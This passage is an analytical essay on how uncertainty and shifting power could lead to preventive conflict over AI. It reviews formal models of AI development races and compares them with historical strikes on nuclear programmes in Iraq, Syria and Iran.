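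This alone would not prevent a deal, because two sides that were equally unsure could still agree on the odds. But a deal can become impossible when their estimates differ. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, B puts its own at 0.6, and each expects war to cost it 0.1 of the prize. A will then want at least 0.6 of the prize and B at least 0.5, which add up to more than the whole. In general, no division satisfies both sides if the sum of their estimates exceeds 1 by more than their combined cost of war.

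Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate. Leaders who know that a rival has secrets should also distrust their own estimates. He argues that analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts because the problem is too complex for them, and he doesn't count such disagreement as a strictly rational cause of war. In AI, this disagreement could matter as much as secrecy, since experts with access to the same public models disagree about what those models could do in a war. Goldstein adds that a bluff may have a larger effect where there is already so much uncertainty.

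### Attacks on suspicion

Hidden capability is most dangerous when it might cause a power shift, which is the case Debs and Monteiro model. The two-year example shows how a state might reason if it suspects a secret build-up.

Suppose the declining side doesn't know whether its rival has a secret programme. If the rival has one, the declining side's chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.2 by next year. Otherwise it will stay at 0.7. Fighting next year would be worth 0.6 to the declining side if there is no programme and 0.1 if there is one. If the rival concedes all of this year's compute, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.54 without a programme and 1.09 with one. War now is worth 1.23, as before. Attacking is therefore the better choice once the declining side thinks the probability of a programme is above about 69%.

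A smaller concession lowers this threshold. If the rival concedes 0.9 of this year's compute, the declining side does better by attacking when it puts the chance that the rival has a programme above 47%. If the rival concedes 0.8, the threshold is 24%. If the declining side's suspicions are right on average, attacks made at 75% suspicion will hit a rival with no programme one time in four, and attacks made at 25% will do so three times in four.

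A very generous offer might arouse suspicion. In this example, a rival without a programme would rather fight than concede more than 0.89 of this year's compute, because it does not expect a large gain next year. Only a rival with a hidden programme would offer more. If the declining side understands this, a rival can concede at most 0.89 without revealing its programme, and the threshold for an attack is about 44%.

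An innocent rival would like to prove that it has no programme, but it would have to account for every place where one could be hidden. It may refuse inspection to protect its trade secrets or military sites, and so look guilty, because a rival with a programme will refuse too. The threat of attack also deters less when the attacker cannot tell which rivals have programmes, since a state that forgoes one may be attacked anyway.

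Uncertainty can also prevent war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know what power shifts are coming, and instead models them as estimating future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than standard models predict. Likewise, in the two-year example, the declining side would certainly attack if it knew its fall was coming, but it stays at peace if it thinks the fall is only 50% likely and the rival concedes all of this year's prize.

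It therefore matters when a rival learns the truth. Debs and Monteiro show that full openness before a state decides to start a programme can deter it from investing. If a state has nearly finished, evidence of its progress may instead convince a rival to attack at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence of a weapons programme. An AI laboratory that disclosed its work a few months before a breakthrough could likewise provoke an attack.

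### Does openness make a race safer?

Openness also affects how carefully rivals work, even if neither would attack the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

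A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
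|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the larger risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader takes fewer precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind, regardless of how capable the two are. Openness is safer in the fourth row, where enmity is low and skill matters less, because a leader that can see it is well ahead takes full precautions. Under secrecy, it would have worried about being overtaken.

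More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk in the third row rises from 8% to 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and from 23% to 45% when every team knows all teams' capabilities. The risk is lowest when no team knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. It poorly describes today's developers, who have years of experience with how much extra compute improves their capability.

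The 2013 model also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption for a race between two states by adding a measure of decisiveness, *m*. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*mk*</sup>), where *k* is its lead in score (capability minus safety). A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 88% if *m* is 20.

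In their main example, capabilities range up to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Openness is then safer than secrecy when *m*, the decisiveness of a lead, is below 6 and riskier when it is above. Two states that know they are close in capability will cut corners on safety if a small lead decides the race, but have little reason to do so if luck matters more. Decisiveness affects the risk less under secrecy, because a state that cannot see its rival's capability doesn't know whether the race is close.

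Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to grow as a technology matures. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it gave speed more priority relative to safety. On this view, openness helps most early in development and becomes more dangerous near the end. They admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, which makes the model less useful to a government deciding whether to disclose a particular AI system.

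Four historical cases illustrate the model, one for each combination of openness or secrecy with a large or small gap. They include the missile race, the South African programme and the space race, in which Sputnik's public launch in 1957 led the United States to speed up its own satellite project. The cases show how the model works but don't test it, because there is only one for each combination and most have several other possible explanations.

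In the model, both sides are less cautious if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, because each takes on the full disadvantage of slowing down but controls only part of the danger. This version probably describes AI better than the basic one, since a developer in second place may also be training dangerous systems.

In both models, the disaster is an accident and neither side can attack the other, which limits what the models imply about preventive conflict. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a large, publicly known gap makes the race safer because the trailing state has little to gain by cutting corners. But if that state also expects the gap to keep growing, knowing about it gives the state a stronger motive for a preventive attack. Disclosure could therefore reduce the risk of an accident while raising the risk of a war.

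### Disclosure on conditions

Rivals may be able to disclose information without letting an opponent exploit it. In many models of bargaining with verifiable evidence, parties reveal their strength voluntarily. The strongest party proves its strength, everyone then assumes that those who stay silent are weaker, and so the next strongest does the same. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which this process fails because proving strength also exposes a weakness.

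Country A doesn't know whether its rival B has a strong or weak army. B also has a vulnerability in one of two places, and A doesn't know which. A would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but would lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it does not attack if it has to guess. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also find the vulnerability. Using the earlier numbers, suppose B would lose 0.1 from a sneak attack. A strong B that admitted inspectors might get an offer slightly above 0.5, but it would lose more from the attack than it gained from the better offer. It therefore refuses the inspection, A makes its low offer, and they fight. An AI developer would face a similar choice if inspectors who came to check what it was training could also learn its algorithms or the gaps in its security.

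DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to do. Each party submits a device, such as a computer program, that reads the other party's device and then decides what to reveal and how to act. For example, B's device could reveal the strength of B's army and B's weak point only if A's device was bound to offer a fair split and not to attack. Otherwise, B's device would reveal nothing and B would fight. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices make possible, in equilibrium, every efficient outcome that leaves each party at least as well off as it would be if the others set out to punish it.

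Two programs that each wait to see what the other will do could wait forever. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton have each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise simulate the other. A cheat can exploit this slightly, gaining up to about 2% of the highest payoff in the game if the probability is 1%. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more.

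The result shows that an efficient deal is possible, but the parties may still fail to reach one, because there may be several such deals and each side may insist on the one that suits it best. The solution also relies on binding commitments, so it solves the problem of private information only for parties that have already solved the commitment problem. A state that expects to be dominant next year would have to commit itself through a device that it could not later switch off or override. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that today's AI systems and human institutions are not transparent enough and cannot make such commitments. Each party would also need evidence that the code it had read controlled the other's behaviour. Neural networks trained separately by different developers might be unable to interpret each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it.

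## Formal models of the AI race

Fearon, Powell and Chadefaux had armies and territory in mind. Researchers who model AI directly have mostly studied how fast rivals choose to develop or deploy a dangerous system. The rivals in these models usually cannot attack each other. The results still bear on preventive conflict, because a rival with its own reasons to slow down threatens a smaller power shift and gives others less reason to attack it.

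### Two countries choosing a pace

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, modelled two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets *A*, while the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability *x*, less than a half, of developing it. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war.

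Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. A country can then expect the following.

| Own choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 4 − *c* |
| Accelerate | 8 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

If *c* is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. If *c* is 3, a country that expects restraint gets 6 by matching it and only 5 by accelerating, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates loses *c* whether or not it accelerates too. The countries then have a coordination problem, and each needs to be confident about what the other will do.

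The switch comes when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 in this example. The danger therefore only has to outweigh what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone, not the whole advantage of being first, which is 8 here.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Suppose that AI earns the same income before AGI at either pace, and that each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. Mutual restraint is then stable, even with *c* at 1, if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below a half. A country that cheats gains only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. Otherwise, it starts a race in which each country loses *c*. A round is in effect the time it takes to detect cheating and respond, so the threat is weaker when detection is slow or AGI is near.

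The main assumption is that both countries know the payoffs and agree about the danger. If one thought *c* was 3 and the other thought it was 1, the less worried country would accelerate and the more worried one would follow.

### Starting from sabotage

In that model, neither country can damage the other's project. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) starts with a single round between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the stable outcome is mutual sabotage. Suppose, for illustration, that each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage, while if only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. With these payoffs, each country would break a promise not to sabotage even if power were not shifting.

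Root next adds "wonder weapons", which an AGI breakthrough might produce. They would upset the military balance and make competition fiercer. In the illustration, such a weapon might reduce the victim's payoff from 1 to −10, so that even a country inclined to risk cooperating would reconsider. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike adds to the instability, as it does in Fearon's theory.

Repeated play also worsens the problem in Root's analysis, but it can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' analysis. One possible reason is that the threat of future punishment deters cheating only if the victim will still be able to punish the cheater, and a decisive breakthrough could remove that ability.

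Root's last addition, the accumulating risk of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, could instead make cooperation on nonproliferation possible. In the illustration, if the shared risk from anything short of full cooperation lowered each country's payoff by more than 1, a lone saboteur would get less than 3 and prefer to cooperate. Retaliation that lowered the saboteur's payoff by more than 1 would have the same effect. Mutual sabotage is therefore a reasonable prediction only where sabotage has little downside for the saboteur or is hard to trace.

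### How the catastrophe cancels

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared danger will not slow the race. Two states can each deploy AGI or wait. The system works safely with probability *π*, in which case it is worth *V*, and deploying it costs *I*. If it is unsafe, both states lose *D*, whichever of them deployed it. The state that waits gets a share *S* of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are

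deploy: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

wait: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first cancels it and leaves (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*. A state therefore deploys whenever *V* is greater than *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however large *D* is.

Suppose *V* is 60, *π* is 0.5, *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and the loser gets nothing. Deploying is worth −30 and waiting is worth −50, so a state deploys even though it expects a loss. If *D* rises to 1,000, the payoffs become −480 and −500, and the state still deploys. With a rival, a state deploys whenever *V* is above 20 in both cases, whereas without one it would deploy only if *V* were above 120 in the first case and 1,020 in the second. Tan calls the range between the thresholds with and without a rival the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets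 worse.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, in which a state that does not strike first survives and gets 0. Let *π* now be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. Striking is better than waiting only if *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* is above zero. With the numbers above, *V* would have to exceed 120. The damage from nuclear war deters the state because the state can avoid it by waiting.

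This contrast comes more from what Tan assumes about the rival than from the technologies. Tan assumes that a nuclear enemy will not launch if the state does not, but that an AI rival will deploy even if the state waits. If a state were certain that its enemy was about to launch, it could not avoid nuclear war by waiting either.

### If the rival might wait

Suppose instead that when one state waits, the other deploys with probability *z*, and otherwise nobody does. If the loser still gets nothing, deploying is better than waiting only if

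*πV* − *I* > (1 − *z*)(1 − *π*)*D*.

The decision depends on *D* again. The worse the catastrophe, the surer a state must be that its rival will deploy before it chooses to deploy too. When *D* is 100, a state deploys only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do so. That threshold rises to 96% when *D* is 1,000 and to 99.6% when *D* is 10,000. Tan's result holds exactly only when *z* is 1.

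Tan's defence is that the race has already begun, so the rival will accelerate by default, and that Abraham and colleagues describe an earlier stage when restraint was still possible. This is a fair argument against pausing alone but a weaker one against a joint pause, since two states may be racing only because each expects the other to. Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements would help, since they leave the payoffs unchanged, but an agreement that each side could verify would change what each expects to happen if it waits.

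*D* also matters again if one state's system is safer than the other's. Tan shows that a state that thinks its own system is safe with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.4 gains an extra 0.1 × *D* by deploying first. Greater danger then speeds up the race, and Tan warns that a limited AI disaster could have this effect. But the effect reverses if waiting would give the rival time to test. If testing raised the probability that the rival's system is safe to 0.7, waiting would be worth −300 and deploying −480 at a *D* of 1,000.

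### Sharing the prize

In the original model, Tan finds that guaranteeing the loser a share can stop premature deployment. The threshold for *V* is 20 if the loser gets nothing, 40 if it gets 25%, 100 if it gets 40% and 200 if it gets 45%. If the two split the value equally, being first brings only the cost of deployment, so neither has a reason to hurry.

Tan compares these thresholds with the choice of a planner who counts both states' losses, and who would deploy only if *V* exceeded 220. The competing states match the planner if the loser's share is

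*S*\* = (1 − *π*)*D* / [*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*],

which is about 45% in the example. The share rises towards a half as the catastrophe gets worse.

Tan suggests a windfall clause, a prior agreement to share the gains from AGI. The winner would have to keep this promise after becoming dominant, when the commitment problem is at its worst. If both states thought the winner was only 50% likely to keep it, a promised 45% share would have an expected value of about 23%, and the threshold would fall from 220 to about 37.

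Tan's other remedy avoids part of this difficulty. A developer would deposit money with an independent custodian before deployment and forfeit it by deploying without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2*D* to match the planner's choice, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much when the risk is global ruin. Smaller deposits would still raise the threshold. Two rival states would also have to find a custodian that neither could coerce.

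### When a moratorium serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a pausing state that wins causes none. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. The better-placed state is more likely to win, but its lead matters less when technological uncertainty, *σ*, is higher.

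The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to match the other. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

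A gap in capability creates a different problem, because the weaker state can take advantage of the leader's caution. If one state in the first row instead has an 88% chance of winning when both choose the same policy, it pauses even against a racing rival once *C* is above about 1.4. The weaker state races against a pausing leader until *C* reaches about 3.6, so between these values the leader pauses and the weaker state races.

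Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it can't establish whether a government puts *C* at 1 or at 10.

The case for pausing alone also depends on the model's assumption that a pausing state keeps developing AI with full precautions. In the first row, such a state still beats an equally capable racing rival 18% of the time, and pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If a pausing state could never win, pausing against a racer would be worth −0.15*C* and racing would be worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. The expected loss from catastrophe would then be the same for both options, as in Tan's model, so no value of *C* would justify pausing alone.

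### Rivals that can react

Developers can usually change pace when they see what a competitor is doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can respond to each other in this way at any moment. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability grows. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only when the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety research.

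In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard, suitably averaged, is below 0.5 in the paper's units, the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The leader's slowdown reduces the danger somewhat because the trailing firm adds none until it catches up. In Tan's model, slowing down does not reduce the danger, because the rival can deploy at once. However, if safety is already far behind, the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model may keep racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

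Secrecy makes the slowdown harder to sustain. When firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of hazards, restraint holds only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard and the other values from Fudenberg and Koh's example, their formula gives a maximum delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. They suggest that independent evaluators working inside the laboratories could help firms see each other's progress sooner.

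Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm's decision to stop is permanent. If rivals see that decision immediately, firms stop earlier when the danger is greater. If rivals learn of it slowly, there can be an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. If, in addition, each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a type that never stops, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Tan's rival, which is certain to deploy, resembles the extreme case of this distrust. Faster detection does not always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

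Laboratories may race more because they compete for a prize than because they neglect the danger they share. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these two forces in a scenario with three laboratories. When the laboratories race, they go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk if it is done before removing the neglect of shared danger, and 65% on average across both orders. These results describe the scenario more than they provide evidence about real laboratories, since Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published forecast and sets the strength of the contest to fit.

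Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the common pace if all of them published their findings at once, because none could then get ahead. Publication would also help foreign rivals, so slowing the race between developers this way could reduce a government's lead over another state.

### Why the models disagree

In most of the models, the prize for winning encourages racing. The models differ in what happens to a party that holds back, and this largely determines whether fear of catastrophe can restrain anyone.

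| Model | What the rival does if one side holds back | Effect of a worse shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | May hold back too | Can make mutual restraint stable |
| Root | Sabotages, in the basic version | Can make cooperation possible |
| Tan | Deploys anyway, and no more safely | None on the decision to deploy |
| Roussel and colleagues | May race, but can still lose | Can make even a lone pause worthwhile |
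| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Catches up, then may slow down | Can rule out permanent racing |

The models by Abraham, Tan, Roussel and their colleagues all leave out hidden capability, although Tan discusses monitoring informally. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while AGI is distant, but to provoke a trailing state into deploying early once that state learns its rival is close to AGI. Other models make information central. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a laboratory's warning about a hazard also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory's project is advanced. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a state could make its restraint credible.

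Only Tan works out how large a share the loser needs. In the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, the loser's payoff is fixed, and neither side can offer to change it. The size of that payoff still matters. In this section's first example, raising *B* from 2 to 6 would halve the danger needed to make mutual restraint stable.

Of these models, only Root's includes the option to attack, and adding that option to Tan's would change its conclusion. Suppose a state could lose *K* to stop its rival's project for good, after which nobody would deploy. With the earlier numbers, attacking would be better than deploying if *K* were below 30 when *D* is 100, and below 480 when *D* is 1,000. The loss from catastrophe, *D*, cancels out when a state compares deploying with waiting, but here it would be a strong motive for preventive attack. Both states would do better still by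 halting, since each would get 0 without the loss from attacking, but each would have to believe that the other had really stopped.

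## The historical record: attacks on nuclear programmes

Nobody can yet test these models against a war over AI. Nuclear programmes are the closest comparison because, like AI projects, they are large technical efforts that rivals can partly see and expect to shift the balance of power.

### Which programmes states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They counted a use of force as an attack only if it was meant to delay a rival's bomb. They counted a state as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised a strike that never took place, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private.

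In later work, the two analysed 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also describes nine pairs of states in which one seriously considered an attack before 2000 but did not carry it out. Most of the 16 attacks came during wars that had already begun, so they should not be counted as 16 separate decisions to start a conflict. For example, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against economic targets, and it might well have done so even if nobody had suspected a weapons programme.

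*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* finds that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states had conflicting foreign policy interests. The estimated effect of past conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is uncertain. According to FORRT's entry on the paper, Fox and colleagues got the same figure in 2020 from the original data and code. This confirms the calculation but not the judgements about which cases to include.

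Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that fear of retaliation or condemnation deterred states from attacking nuclear programmes. Some individual cases suggest otherwise. Fuhrmann reports that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military costs, and that India decided against striking Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. With so few attacks, a statistical test could easily miss a deterrent that worked only occasionally. The finding is also less surprising given the two-year example, in which greater damage from war barely discourages an attack until the damage becomes large.

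### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) finds only two peacetime strikes on nuclear programmes in the seven decades since 1941. Israel carried out both, against states it had fought in several wars.

The first was Osiraq, a French-built reactor in Iraq. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said after the raid that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed. In terms of the two-year example, Begin expected an enormous loss from waiting. Israel knew exactly where the reactor was, but the reactor's purpose was open to dispute because France had supplied it for peaceful use and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had it under safeguards. The raid did Israel little harm. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and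 Iraq was already at war with Iran, whose aircraft had slightly damaged the reactor the year before.

In Syria, the target was a reactor at al Kibar, built with North Korean help, that had not yet started up. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but expected "severe blowback" from an attack without warning or an announced justification. Israel then destroyed the reactor on its own, and few foreign leaders objected. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

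Israel attacked the suspected Syrian reactor, although the United States also knew about it and had the stronger air force. Israel had more to fear from a Syrian bomb, which fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that perceived threat matters more than ease of attack.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. That had changed by June 2025, after Iran fired directly on Israel in April and October 2024.

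Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 21 June. Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to Scientific American. The attackers knew where the main enrichment plants were but knew less about Iran's intentions and its stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors had been unable to track centrifuge production since 2021 and that the IAEA saw no evidence of a structured weapons programme.

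Inspectors were close to reducing the intelligence problem when the bombing began. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and they planned to visit it the next day. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* describes three rounds of talks between Iran and the United States in February 2026. An Iranian official proposed diluting the country's 60%-enriched uranium inside Iran and readmitting inspectors to the bombed sites in return for full sanctions relief. The United States wanted Iran to send the uranium abroad and stop enrichment. Oman, the mediator, announced a breakthrough after the third round on 26 February. It said technical teams would meet the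 following Monday, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran two days before the planned meeting.

Each side had reason to doubt the other's promises. Iran could later re-enrich uranium that it had diluted at home. The United States could restore sanctions after lifting them, as President Trump had done in 2018 when he left the 2015 nuclear agreement even though Iran was complying with it. Sending the uranium abroad would have reduced the risk of re-enrichment, but it would have made the return of sanctions more dangerous for Iran, which would have given up its main bargaining asset.

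The evidence that Iran was rebuilding was ambiguous. Kyiv Post's *Iran Says Natanz Nuclear Site Hit in US-Israeli Strikes* reports that satellite images from early February showed new roofs on damaged buildings at Natanz and Isfahan. The roofs might have been part of a repair, or might only have hidden what was beneath them. CSIS judged that Iran had made no significant effort to restore its key sites, while Trump said that it had tried to rebuild.

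The nuclear programme explains only part of the 2026 war. Trump's stated aims also included destroying Iran's missiles and navy, weakening its allied militias and changing its regime. Few valuable nuclear targets remained, and the Arms Control Association found that the first round of strikes hit none. The war has caused far more harm than the Israeli raids of 1981 and 2007. Iran struck several neighbouring states and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz, retaliation of a kind Fuhrmann had warned about years earlier.

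### The Soviet Union before 1949 and China before 1964

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and knew that it would eventually lose its monopoly, but had little idea when. In July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A government that expects its monopoly to last four more years has little reason to attack now. American intelligence also knew little about where the most important plants were, so a strike on the programme alone was hardly possible. The alternative was a general war, in which American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe. Fuhrmann records that some members of the American elite called for preventive strikes in the 1950s, by which time the Soviet Union could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

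The United States came closer to acting against China's programme. President Kennedy feared that a bomb would make Beijing more aggressive, and his officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. American satellites had photographed several of the sites, but analysts again misjudged the timing. In August 1964 they expected no test before the end of the year, but China held one on 16 October. Some officials also doubted that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power enough to justify the risk of war.

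| Programme | Expected shift in power | Knowledge of the targets | Likely cost of striking | Attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | A hostile state with several bombs | One known reactor of disputed purpose | Low | Yes |
| Syria, 2007 | A hostile state's first reactor | One known reactor | Low for Israel | Yes |
| Iran, 2025 | Material for about ten bombs | Main plants known, stocks and intentions less so | Missile attacks, perhaps a regional war | Yes |
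| Soviet Union, before 1949 | End of the American monopoly | Poor | War in Europe | No |
| China, before 1964 | A small arsenal facing a very large one | Several sites known, timing misjudged | War with China | No |

The size of the expected shift in power does not explain why states attacked some nuclear programmes and not others. The Soviet bomb changed the balance of power more than an Iraqi or Syrian one could have, and the United States let it happen. Known targets and a low risk to the attacker explain the pattern better, although Iran fits less well than Iraq and Syria.

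A deal can also replace an attack. William Perry, the US defence secretary, later said that the United States had been prepared to risk war over North Korea's nuclear programme in 1994, but the two governments negotiated the Agreed Framework instead. The deal ended the crisis only temporarily, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Iraq in 2003: a war over a programme that did not exist

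The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to stop a suspected nuclear programme, and found afterwards that the programme did not exist. Saddam Hussein had agreed in September 2002 to readmit UN inspectors after nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous.

Debs and Monteiro, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, attribute the Iraq war to uncertainty. They cite Robert Jervis's judgement that Western governments could not responsibly have concluded from the available intelligence that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended. On this account, the invasion resembles the attacks in their model that states launch on suspicion, which sometimes hit a state that is not pursuing weapons. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, likewise find that "mistaken" preventive wars can arise when one state cannot fully observe another's progress.

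A reply to Debs and Monteiro, also on Duck of Minerva, gives more weight to the commitment problem. It argues that inspections make it more expensive to build a weapon, so a state under inspection can more credibly promise not to build one. On this view, inspectors both gather information and reduce what the state would gain by cheating.

The two explanations differ on what American leaders would have done if they had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no nuclear programme. That knowledge would have removed the nuclear case for war if uncertainty was the cause, but under a commitment problem they might have invaded anyway, because Iraq could have started a programme once the sanctions and inspections ended. Debs and Monteiro describe a broad consensus in Washington that Saddam intended to acquire a nuclear arsenal. Inspectors could not have disproved that intention, even by showing that Iraq's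 sites were empty. The two problems were probably hard to separate in practice, since doubts about a state's current weapons programme matter more when nobody trusts its promises about what it will do later.

### What the attacks achieved

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme modestly and that the wartime attacks delayed it less, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where to aim. In 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's heavy water, and set back production by a few months. In 1991 the United States heavily damaged some Iraqi nuclear facilities but missed others because it did not know they existed.

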